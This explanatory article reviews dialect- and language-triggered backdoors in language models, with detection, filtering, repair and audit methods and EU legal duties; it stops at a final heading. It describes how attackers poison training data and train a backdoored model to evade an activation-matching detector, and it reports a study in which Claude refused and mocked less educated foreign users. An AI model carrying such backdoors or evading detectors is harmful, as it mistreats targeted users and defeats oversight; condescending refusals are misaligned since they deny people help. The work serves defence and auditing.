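Microsoft also found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, which makes the search easier because the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase. If the trigger is a dialect such as AAVE, a tester's imperfect version might be enough to reveal the backdoor. People who write in similar ways could also receive the payload.

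Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed chatbot. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a defence against triggers with no fixed wording. They fine-tune a clean public model until its internal activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. The clean model learns how the suspect handles these prompts, but it isn't trained on the hidden behaviour if none of them contains the trigger.

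The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how far their activations differ. For a prompt *x*, one of their two scores is:

$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\frac{\langle h_\ell^{r}(x),h_\ell^{s}(x)\rangle}{\lVert h_\ell^{r}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell^{s}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

Here *h<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>s</sup>*(*x*) is the suspect model's activation vector at layer *ℓ*, and *h<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>r</sup>*(*x*) is the fine-tuned clean model's. The score is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction at every layer. Neither model has to generate an answer.

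They tested it on eight backdoored models, including four they had trained to respond to the meaning of a prompt. The table gives this score for those four models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| What activates the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
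| A federal employee asking for a policy opinion | 7.0 | 3.7 |

A real defender wouldn't have the triggered prompts, so the researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts written by Claude Opus 4.7. They didn't tell Claude about the backdoors, but they asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. For the emotional-distress backdoor, the top ten groups scored 0.62, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.02. An auditor reading down the list would have had a good chance of noticing what was wrong.

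That backdoor resembles a proxy trigger because distressed users activate it by explaining how they feel. Unlike a dialect trigger, though, it depends mainly on the content of a message rather than its style. If all the test prompts were in Standard English, none would contain an AAVE trigger, however many subjects they covered. A defender could fix this by adding groups of prompts in AAVE.

A harder problem is that the ordinary prompts used for matching could contain the trigger. If 1% of the 10,000 were in AAVE, the clean model would train on 100 triggered prompts and might learn the backdoor too, which would shrink the difference between the models. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if common prompts activate the hidden behaviour.

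The defender could remove AAVE from the matching prompts, but then even an untampered suspect might differ from the clean model on AAVE, because the two had not been trained to match on it. To interpret a high score, the defender would need to know how high untampered models usually score on AAVE.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to evade it by training the backdoored model to stay close to a clean one. The researchers tested this only on the Harry Potter backdoor, where even the mildest version cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to less than 50%. The strongest version pushed the most revealing group of prompts down to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

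### Language signals inside a model

Models have internal signals for the language they are processing, so a defender might try to detect a language backdoor by monitoring those signals. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether this could work. Both studied the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless Latin phrases that switch the output language.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For models of three sizes, it identified the ten heads that mattered most to the trigger (set *A*) and the ten that mattered most when the model continued French or German text normally (set *B*). It measured their overlap with the Jaccard index:

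$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning that three to six of the ten heads were the same. By chance, it would average less than 0.01. The paper concludes that the trigger takes over parts of the model that already handle language, and suggests that defenders could monitor those parts.

Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish French from English using the activations at each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. When the trigger was present, the classifiers identified the text as English through much of the second half of the model, even though the model was about to write French. Corrupting the activations at the prompt's last token stopped the trigger from working at any layer, so the trigger's signal must have been present in those layers. They warn that a defence that looks for ordinary language signals in the intermediate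 layers would miss the trigger completely.

The two findings mostly concern different layers. The shared heads that stand out most for French are in layers 27 and 30 of the model's 32, while the classifiers failed most clearly in layers 17 to 26. The signal could therefore travel in an unfamiliar form and then use the ordinary language heads near the end. Kulumba and colleagues say their results for the final layer confirm the earlier study.

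Kulumba and colleagues found no component between layers 8 and 30 that strengthened the French signal, apart from an unstable effect in layer 17. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that heads in layers 27 and 30 are important, but the studies used different measures, which may explain the disagreement.

If the trigger were German instead of a Latin phrase, the ordinary German signal would be present for every German prompt, in clean and backdoored models alike. Monitoring it would show only that the prompt was in German. A useful detector would have to find a connection between that signal and the payload.

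### Filtering the training data

Developers who have the training data can try to remove the poisoned examples. Jagielski and colleagues tested several such defences against their subpopulation attacks. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples it fits worst.

TRIM, which discards the training examples a model fits worst, can remove the wrong ones. In a small artificial dataset, the researchers attacked a group of 20 genuine points by adding 30 with the opposite label. The model learned the wrong label for the group because most of its examples now had it. The genuine points then fitted worst, so TRIM discarded them and made the attack more effective.

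TRIM had mixed results on face photos, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of poisoned examples to remove. At the highest poisoning rate, it reduced the damage to the worst-affected group from 48 percentage points to zero. Damage to another group rose from 24 points to 26.

Activation clustering flags training examples that the model represents differently from others with the same label. Against one attack, it removed all of the few dozen poisoned photos, but it discarded about 1,800 photos in total, or 25.7% of the training set. Damage to the target group fell only from 22.2 points to 18.8, while accuracy for everyone else dropped by 3.8 points.

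A filter can also make a dialect backdoor stronger if it discards too much of the clean dialect text. Suppose there are *B* poisoned examples in the dialect and *C* clean ones, and the filter removes a share *b* of the poisoned examples and *c* of the clean ones. The poisoned share of what remains is:

$$\pi'=\frac{(1-b)B}{(1-b)B+(1-c)C}$$

Filtering lowers the poisoned share only if *b*, the fraction of poisoned examples removed, is greater than *c*, the fraction of clean examples removed. With 250 poisoned AAVE examples and 1,000 clean ones, the poisoned share is 20%. If a filter removes 40% of the poisoned examples and 60% of the clean ones, 150 and 400 remain, and the share rises to 27%. The developer has removed 100 poisoned examples, but AAVE speakers are less well protected, and the model has less than half as much of their dialect to learn from.

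Filters that discard dialect text are a realistic concern. The language-identification program that Blodgett and colleagues tested in 2016 rejected African-American-aligned tweets at nearly twice the rate of white-aligned ones. A filter like TRIM could do something similar, because a model trained mostly on Standard English usually fits AAVE less well.

A filter that checks only the answers would reduce this problem, since the dialect of the question wouldn't be part of its input. It could catch obvious insults, but subtle stereotypes and wrong advice in a polite tone would be harder to detect.

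### A limit on automatic defences

Jagielski and colleagues' theorem, which rules out automatic defences for some models, assumes that the data comes from *k* non-overlapping groups and that each example has one of two labels. It also assumes that the algorithm is "locally dependent", roughly meaning that it makes one decision for a whole group using only that group's examples.

Under these assumptions, for any dataset *D* of *n* examples, there is a poisoned set *D<sub>p</sub>* of at most *n*/*k* examples such that every algorithm *A* of this kind satisfies:

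$$P\big[A(D\cup D_p)=A(D)\big]<\tfrac12$$

This means the poisoned data will more likely than not change the resulting model. The bound is intuitive because the smallest of *k* groups has at most *n*/*k* examples. If an attacker adds an equal number with the opposite label, no one can tell from the data which half is genuine.

The second part of the theorem shows that if the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, an attack with fewer than 2α*n* examples is enough with a probability of at least 1 − *e*<sup>−α*n*/2</sup>. For a group that supplies 1% of 100,000 examples, fewer than 2,000 poisoned examples are almost certain to be enough.

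The theorem's assumptions hold for some simple algorithms, such as those that copy the label of the nearest training examples. Neural networks may meet them only approximately, which would be consistent with the gradual failures in the researchers' experiments. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a defence could stop much smaller attacks.

The theorem doesn't rule out defences that use human judgement. Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking the model against a carefully labelled set of examples from diverse groups, though the developer has to know which groups to include. A chatbot's answers also contain information that the theorem's two labels don't. If half the answers to a set of AAVE questions were helpful and half were racist, a reader could tell which half to remove without counting how many there were of each.

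### Translating or standardising prompts

Translating every prompt into English would remove a German trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest this defence in *BadLingual*, but they didn't test it and advise against using it for all prompts. Translation introduces errors, loses meanings specific to a language or culture, and prevents the model from using what it knows about the original language. For example, a German speaker might ask whether to address a new colleague as "du" or "Sie". Both words mean "you" in English, so a careless translation would make the question meaningless.

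The system would usually have to translate the answer back as well, which could introduce more errors. Everyone except English speakers would get a slower and less accurate service. Attackers could also target the translation software, as Xu and colleagues showed in their experiments by poisoning translations of "immigrant".

The equivalent defence for a dialect is to rewrite prompts in the standard variety. Software that changed "They been left" (they left long ago) to "They have been left" would wrongly suggest that someone had abandoned them. Rewriting would also defeat the purpose of some requests, such as help with dialogue for a character who speaks AAVE. To defend against a backdoor triggered by legal prose, the software would have to paraphrase contracts, where a small change in wording can alter someone's obligations.

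Developers could avoid most of these costs by rewriting prompts only when they test the model with matched pairs, leaving users' own messages alone.

### Adding clean examples

Instead of removing dialect text, a developer can add more of it with good answers. To reduce the poisoned share of a dialect's examples to π when there are *B* poisoned ones, the number of clean examples needed is:

$$C=\frac{B(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

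Diluting 250 poisoned examples to a 5% share takes 4,750 clean examples. A developer who already had 1,000 would need 3,750 more. Lin and colleagues hired 13 AAVE speakers, who rewrote 1,216 problems, so producing 3,750 examples would be about three times as much work. Reducing the share to 1% would take 24,750 clean examples in total.

The developer has to guess which dialect the attacker chose but doesn't need to know the payload. Guessing a dialect is easier than guessing a nonsense string, since there are a limited number of dialects that many users write in. The extra text should also help the model understand those users, even if there is no backdoor.

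Experiments with other triggers suggest this defence helps but is unreliable. It weakened the Generation Z trigger used by You and colleagues, but in Lackner's experiments with mixed languages it made a real difference only in the smallest model.

The source of the clean text may matter too. If one chatbot wrote the clean AAVE text and another wrote the attacker's, the model might learn to tell them apart and keep the backdoor for the attacker's version. Text from many real speakers would better protect people who speak AAVE, although the backdoor might still respond to test prompts that resemble the poisoned examples.

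### Repairing a model

Someone who suspects that a finished model has a backdoor can try to train it out. Microsoft notes that researchers at Anthropic tried several kinds of safety training on a model whose backdoor was triggered by a deployment marker, and none removed it. Training on data that never contains the trigger is unlikely to change what the model does when the trigger appears. Defenders have an advantage with dialects, because they can include ordinary AAVE questions in the new data without knowing whether AAVE is the trigger.

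Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two defences on Llama 2 models that had learned to speak negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. As with a dialect, users supply the trigger themselves, and the payload has no fixed wording. The attacker was the model's provider and could poison from 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning data.

The first defence, CROW, fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer, because backdoored inputs tend to cause irregular changes. The second, CleanGen, runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model assigns a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with the trusted model's choice.

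GPT-5-nano rated how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The untampered model's answers scored 0.13. The researchers also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the untampered model got 46%. The table averages the results for each attack's basic form across the three topics and four poisoning rates.

| How the attacker trained the model | Negativity: no defence, CROW, CleanGen | MMLU accuracy: no defence, CROW, CleanGen |
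|---|---|---|
| On biased answers from GPT-4 | 0.38, 0.40, 0.14 | 46%, 40%, 46% |
| On biased answers from Llama 2 | 0.21, 0.12, 0.14 | 43%, 32%, 47% |
| By preference training | 0.29, 0.16, 0.13 | 36%, 29%, 46% |

CROW didn't reduce the average bias from the strongest attack, and it lowered accuracy in every case. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores 32% has lost most of the knowledge the test measures.

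CleanGen removed nearly all the bias without lowering accuracy, but the test was unusually favourable to it because the trusted model was the same clean Llama 2 the attacker had started from. Anyone who had that model could use it instead. CleanGen also has to keep two models in memory, which roughly doubles the computing resources needed.

CleanGen's success for AAVE speakers would also depend on how well the trusted model handles their dialect. If that model gave poorer answers to questions written in AAVE, CleanGen could replace the attacker's bias with the trusted model's own. Das and colleagues didn't compare dialects, and MMLU wouldn't show whether a defence had made a model worse at understanding AAVE.

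Another way to repair a model is pruning, which commonly removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, in the hope that some exist only for the backdoor. If the clean data is nearly all in Standard English, neurons that help the model understand AAVE may also look unused. If it contains plenty of AAVE, the neurons that recognise the trigger will be active and may survive.

The Gaperon experiments show that a backdoor can be hard to separate from ordinary language ability. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that disabling attention heads shared by the German trigger and normal German made the models worse at predicting German text, even without the trigger. Disabling the equivalent French heads had no significant effect in the two larger models. The paper attributes the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, so this kind of repair may do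 the most damage to the languages a model knows least well.

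## Fairness audits as a way to find backdoors

A backdoor triggered by a nonsense string can survive extensive testing because only the attacker knows the string. Six lower-case letters can form about 309 million strings, so an auditor who tried one every second would need nearly ten years to try them all. Dialects are publicly known, so anyone who tests a chatbot in the right one can see the harm, even without suspecting an attack.

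A fairness audit compares how well a system serves different groups of people. If auditors ask a chatbot the same questions in AAVE and in Standard English, they are also testing for an AAVE backdoor. They don't need the model's weights or training data, so a tenants' association could run a small audit itself. Xue and colleagues point out that fairness tools miss BadFair's inserted trigger because they run on ordinary test data, which doesn't contain it. A dialect trigger lacks that protection because test questions written in the dialect contain the trigger.

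Even if a large test set includes some AAVE, developers can miss a backdoor by looking only at the overall rate of harmful answers. Suppose 200 of 10,000 prompts are in AAVE, and a backdoor raises the rate of harmful answers to them from 1% to 50%. The total number of harmful answers rises from 100 to 198, so the overall rate goes from 1% to just under 2%. A developer might attribute that increase to some other change in training, but a separate figure for AAVE would make the problem obvious.

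### Choosing varieties and writing matched pairs

Auditors first have to decide which varieties to test. Widely used varieties are obvious candidates, but those that are scarce in the training data may be more vulnerable to backdoors. Testing varieties similar to the suspected trigger also helps. For example, an audit of AAVE could include Southern English and casual Standard English.

Lin and colleagues used a similar control. They added typos to Standard English problems until the text was as hard for language models to predict as the AAVE versions. The larger models still did worse on AAVE, so unfamiliar text alone didn't explain the gap.

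The next step is to write matched pairs, ideally with people who speak the dialect. In Lin and colleagues' study, 13 AAVE speakers rewrote the problems, and other AAVE speakers edited the rewrites to sound natural. People who didn't speak AAVE then checked that the numbers and conditions were unchanged. The team used GPT-4o to find remaining errors, and a person reviewed everything it flagged. Faulty rewrites went back to the speakers until they passed.

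Wu and colleagues started instead from 17,479 real AAVE tweets. A Gemini model translated each one into Standard English, then back into AAVE. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the results. In 91.3% of cases, all three agreed on whether the meaning had survived. They agreed less often (79.6%) on whether the back-translated AAVE sounded natural.

The back-translation helps to separate a model's reaction to dialect from translation errors. Wu and colleagues asked models to label the sentiment of each version, and measured how often the AAVE and Standard English labels matched:

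$$\mathrm{cDGI}=P\big(y^{\text{AAVE}}=y^{\text{SAE}}\mid y^{\text{AAVE}}=y^{\text{back}}\big)$$

Here *y* is the model's label for the original AAVE, the Standard English translation (SAE) or the back-translation. The calculation includes only tweets for which the model gives both AAVE versions the same label and the speakers found the back-translation natural. For Gemma 3, the match rate was 84.9% without these conditions and 86.6% with them, so translation errors apparently explained little of the disagreement.

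This measure could miss a backdoor that responds to real AAVE but not to Gemini's version, because the two texts would get different labels and the calculation would leave them out. Anyone using the method to look for backdoors should also examine the excluded tweets.

Machine-written prompts are a cheaper way to cover more varieties of English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a study of housing scenarios, took 260 AAVE tweets with Standard English equivalents and used a language model to write Nigerian English versions. Two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them for meaning and authenticity. The paper acknowledges that these versions still reflect how a language model imitates Nigerian writing. Such text may still be good enough for a first search for backdoors.

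### What to measure

Auditors don't know the payload, so they need to measure several outcomes. Accuracy on questions with known answers would reveal a backdoor that makes the model give wrong answers, but not one that makes it insult the user and then answer correctly. Counting refusals would catch a model that turns people away. Toxicity classifiers can find slurs, but they would probably miss a polite suggestion that a tenant give up a legal right. Detecting stereotypes and bad advice usually requires a human reader or another language model as a judge.

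An automatic scorer can create a gap between dialects or hide one. If *h* is the true rate of harmful answers, *s* is the share of harmful answers that the scorer catches and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, the measured rate is:

$$m=sh+f(1-h)$$

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful in each dialect, and the scorer catches 80% of them. If the chatbot replies to AAVE users partly in AAVE, the scorer might wrongly flag 5% of the harmless answers to those users but only 1% of the harmless answers in Standard English. The measured rates of harmful answers would be 5.8% and 1.8%, a four-point gap that comes entirely from the scorer.

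Such errors are plausible. The six models that Wu and colleagues tested gave different sentiment labels to the AAVE and Standard English versions of 15% to 53% of tweets, so using these models to judge tone would be risky. Auditors can reduce the problem by hiding the question from the scorer and by checking the scorer on answers that AAVE speakers have rated. Lin and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using problems with known answers.

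The model's settings can also affect what an audit finds. To make their results reproducible, Lin and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable next token. Tests at that setting can miss a payload that isn't the model's most probable answer, so auditors should use the settings and system prompt that the chatbot's users get, and ask each question more than once.

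### How many prompts an audit needs

The number of prompts depends mainly on how large a difference the auditors want to detect. Suppose they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and are willing to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of prompts in each variety is roughly:

$$n=\frac{\Big(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

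Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the harm rates in the two varieties, and *p̄* is their average. The *z* values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. To distinguish a harm rate of 5% from one of 1%, the auditors need about 285 prompts in each variety.

An audit usually makes many comparisons, which increases the risk of a false alarm. With 50 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 92% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons, giving 0.1% here. At that threshold, the audit needs about 620 prompts in each variety.

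| Harm rates to distinguish | One comparison | 50 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | 5,040 | 7,090 |
| 1% and 5% | 285 | 620 | 870 |
| 1% and 20% | 40 | 88 | 123 |
| 1% and 50% | 12 | 26 | 36 |

The smallest figures are rough because the formula is less accurate for small samples. Still, a backdoor that works half the time is easy to find once someone tests the right dialect. If Abbas and colleagues used 50 prompts per run, as their percentages suggest, they could reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one of about 17%, but not from one of 5%.

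Lin and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which is slightly less strict than the standard Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms and can find more real differences.

They also used McNemar's test, which takes advantage of matched pairs by counting only those with different outcomes. If *b* questions get a harmful answer only in AAVE and *c* only in Standard English:

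$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose that out of 285 pairs, 13 go wrong only in AAVE, 2 only in Standard English and 1 in both. The result is 8.1, which is above the usual threshold of 3.84 but below the 10.8 that 50 comparisons would require.

Pairing can also reduce the number of prompts needed, but only if errors in Standard English and AAVE are related. If every question the model got wrong in Standard English also went wrong in AAVE, about 195 pairs would be enough to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 5% one.

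A developer can run the same pairs before and after training on data from outsiders and calculate the excess effect. This takes somewhat more prompts, because the developer has to estimate four rates instead of two. If three of the rates are 1% and the fourth is 5%, the developer needs about 380 prompts in each variety, assuming the outcomes are independent.

### Dialects combined with topics

An audit can test the right dialect and still miss a backdoor that works only on certain subjects. Huang and colleagues' idea of combining a language with a trigger word is one version of this. An attacker could similarly make a model give bad answers only to housing questions written in AAVE. Testing the model on AAVE mathematics problems or Standard English housing questions would not reveal the backdoor.

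Kearns, Neel and colleagues described in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) how a system can treat men and women equally on average, and Black and white people equally on average, while treating Black women and white men badly. Finding the worst-treated combination can be computationally hard when there are many attributes.

An attacker who controlled training could try to hide a dialect backdoor in the same way. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in both dialects on each of 50 equally common topics. If the backdoor cut accuracy on AAVE housing questions to 30%, average accuracy in AAVE would fall by one percentage point. Raising AAVE accuracy on the other 49 topics by about one point would offset this.

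Testing every combination of variety and topic separately takes a lot of prompts. With 20 varieties and 50 topics, there are 1,000 combinations, which require 285,000 prompts at 285 each. Correcting for 1,000 comparisons raises the total to about 870,000. All 20 varieties can share one set of Standard English questions, so those add relatively few prompts.

Running 285,000 prompts may be affordable, but having speakers write them would be much harder, since that is about 234 times the number of problems that speakers rewrote for Lin and colleagues. Auditors could use a language model to write most of the prompts, then ask speakers to write new ones wherever a gap appears.

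The audit needs far fewer prompts if it looks only for severe harm. Auditors need about 36 prompts per combination, or 36,000 in total, to distinguish a 50% harm rate from 1% after correcting for 1,000 comparisons. Combining all the topics into one test would take more prompts. If the backdoor affects only housing, one of 50 topics, it raises the average harm rate in AAVE from 1% to about 2%. Detecting that increase takes more than 2,300 AAVE prompts. Testing each topic separately takes 1,800, at 36 per topic, and also shows which topic is affected.

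Auditors can't find a backdoor triggered by a language variety they haven't tested, however they divide the prompts. This is the most serious weakness of the method, because people who run audits are likely to know about AAVE but may never have heard of some smaller dialects. Auditors could ask users which varieties they write in, or let them submit their own test questions.

### Existing test sets

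Several public datasets could provide material for an audit. Most of those in the table cover English.

| Test set | Varieties | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ReDial | AAVE and Standard English | Programming, logic, mathematics and planning |
| REAL-AAE | AAVE and Standard English | Sentiment labels and choice of continuation |
| EnDive | AAVE, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian, Jamaican and Standard American English | Reading, logic, mathematics and programming, among others |
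| VALUE | AAVE and Standard English | Language understanding |
| BESSTIE | British, Indian and Australian English | Sarcasm and sentiment |
| M-MD3 | US and Indian English | Predicting a word from a conversation |
| ViDia2Std | Vietnamese dialects and standard Vietnamese | Converting dialect to the standard form |

Lin and colleagues' dataset is called ReDial, and Wu and colleagues' is called REAL-AAE. *DiaLLM* (2026) used VALUE and BESSTIE to evaluate models adapted to dialects. It describes BESSTIE as the only English dialect benchmark that specifically covers British, Indian and Australian English, the three varieties the paper studied. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reviews M-MD3 and ViDia2Std. ViDia2Std, the Vietnamese dataset, has more than 13,000 sentence pairs from all 63 provinces, so it could supply matched pairs for many regional varieties.

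None of these datasets directly tests whether a chatbot insults its users or gives them bad advice. ReDial might reveal a backdoor that produces wrong answers, but not one limited to medical or financial questions, because it has none. A model that gave stereotyped answers only to AAVE speakers could score normally on every test in the table. Auditors would have to add open-ended questions and score the answers for harms such as insults, stereotypes and bad advice.

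*EnDive* (2025) shows how easily a test can produce a false alarm. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 35.5% in AAVE and 88.9% in Standard American English. When prompted to reason step by step, it scored 90.0% and 89.5%. Scores in the other four dialects rose similarly, from 33–35% to at least 89%. Perhaps the model had been trying to answer the dialect versions without working them out. An auditor who saw only the first results might suspect a very broad backdoor, even though changing the prompt was enough to remove the gap.

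On a set of logic problems called FOLIO, the model scored 60.1% in AAVE and 72.5% in Standard American English. The gap remained with step-by-step reasoning, at 59.7% and 73.2%. A gap that persists across different prompts is more likely to reflect a real difference in how the model handles the dialect, though not necessarily a planted one.

### What a recent system card covers

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has sections on political bias, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. That benchmark asks questions about people from different social groups but doesn't test whether a model treats users differently based on how they write, so a model that mistreated AAVE speakers could still do well on it.

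The card also covers two multilingual tests, GMMLU and MILU, and notes that output quality varies by language. These tests could reveal a backdoor that makes the model give wrong answers in one of the tested languages, provided someone checks the scores for each language. They wouldn't reveal a backdoor that adds insults to correct answers. None of the card's section headings mentions dialects, although Anthropic may have tested them without giving them their own section.

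### Bias and poisoning in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with bias and poisoning in separate articles. Both articles apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not automatically to a general chatbot.

Under the amended Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, providers must examine their datasets for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative and suit the people and places the system is intended for. A provider of hiring software in Germany would therefore have good reason to test it on applications written by people who learned German as a second language, though the article doesn't mention dialects or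 language proficiency.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. This wording fits a dishonest data contributor better than a provider that plants a backdoor in its own model.

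A dialect backdoor falls under both articles and could be missed if a different team handles each one. The security team might test the hiring software for inserted strings but never try second-language German. The fairness team might find that second-language applicants get lower scores, treat this as ordinary bias and add more training data without checking whether anyone had tampered with the old data. Article 10 also requires appropriate practices for recording where data came from, and those records could help the security team trace a suspicious set of examples.

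The legal analysis in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unwanted changes in a model's output, and notes that either kind can affect the model's training data or its inputs. A dialect backdoor combines adversarial and non-adversarial causes, because an attacker poisons the training data but an ordinary user provides the input.

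Neither article's duties for high-risk systems apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set their start dates at December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and August 2, 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

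The same regulation lets some high-risk products satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the conditions of a separate EU law on the security of digital products. That doesn't remove the duty to check for bias under Article 10.

### Limits on using sensitive data

Auditors can test matched prompts without knowing anyone's ethnicity. But to find out which users a backdoor harms, they may need to link real conversations to users' ethnic origin, which EU law treats as a special category of personal data.

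Article 10(5) of the Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses that provision. The July 2026 regulation deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which is already in force. It also extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, so the permission can now cover chatbots. Article 4a explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias in these additional cases.

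The processing must be strictly necessary, and it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect people's privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
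- Its records explain why it needed the data.

In January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, the National Law Review reported.

The first condition makes it hard to justify using sensitive data when matched prompts would answer the question. If a developer only wants to know whether AAVE prompts get worse answers, prompts written by paid speakers should be enough. They aren't enough to measure a trigger's reach and precision among real users, because invented prompts can't show how often members of a group write in the dialect.

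The ban on access by other parties could also make it difficult for a provider to share the data with an independent auditor, though outsiders can still test the chatbot with their own prompts. The July regulation also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, request documents kept under the Act from the authority that supervises the AI system. The authority must obtain them from the provider if necessary. An equality body that received complaints from speakers of one dialect could use this power to check whether the provider had ever tested the chatbot in that dialect.

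## Telling a planted backdoor from ordinary bias

An audit can show that a chatbot gives AAVE speakers worse answers, but not whether anyone intended it. Models treat groups differently even when nobody has tampered with their training data, so a gap alone is weak evidence of an attack.

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a planted dialect backdoor and that every such model fails an audit. If 30% of the other models also fail because of ordinary bias, about 301 models fail in total, and only one of them has a backdoor. In general, a piece of evidence *e* changes the odds of a backdoor as follows:

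$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid e)}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{ordinary})}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{planted})}{P(e\mid\text{ordinary})}$$

Failing the audit raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to only 0.3%. Further evidence that is 100 times as likely in a backdoored model as in one with ordinary bias would raise it to about 25%.

### Worse answers for less educated and foreign users

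In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether models answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. They put short biographies in front of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described a man from a Russian village who had little schooling and imperfect English. The table shows how often each model refused to answer.

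| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude's refusals look like those of a model with a backdoor that has a two-part trigger. Being foreign or less educated alone made almost no difference to the refusal rate, but being both roughly tripled it. Claude also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on particular topics, such as nuclear power and female health. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 43.7% of the time, and sometimes imitated broken English.

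Poole-Dayan and colleagues don't suggest that anyone planted this behavior. They think preference training may be partly responsible, because it could make a model less likely to answer people it might mislead. Raters who know little about a subject may also reward answers that confirm what they already believe. Prejudice against non-native speakers in the training data could add to both effects.

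In a separate test, the researchers used pairs of biographies that differed only in education. Claude got 94.8% of the science questions right for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated one. For Americans, the scores were 94.1% and 91.7%.

Llama's results show why the choice of baseline matters. The model scored 88.7% on the science questions without a biography, 74.3% with the less educated American's biography, and 67.4% with the highly educated American's. Adding any biography seems to have lowered its score, so an auditor who compared only the first two scores would have found a large gap and blamed it on education.

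A language model wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, although a memory feature can supply similar details from earlier conversations. All three tested models came out in 2023 or 2024, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work in conference proceedings in March 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots.

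### Existing prejudice against AAVE

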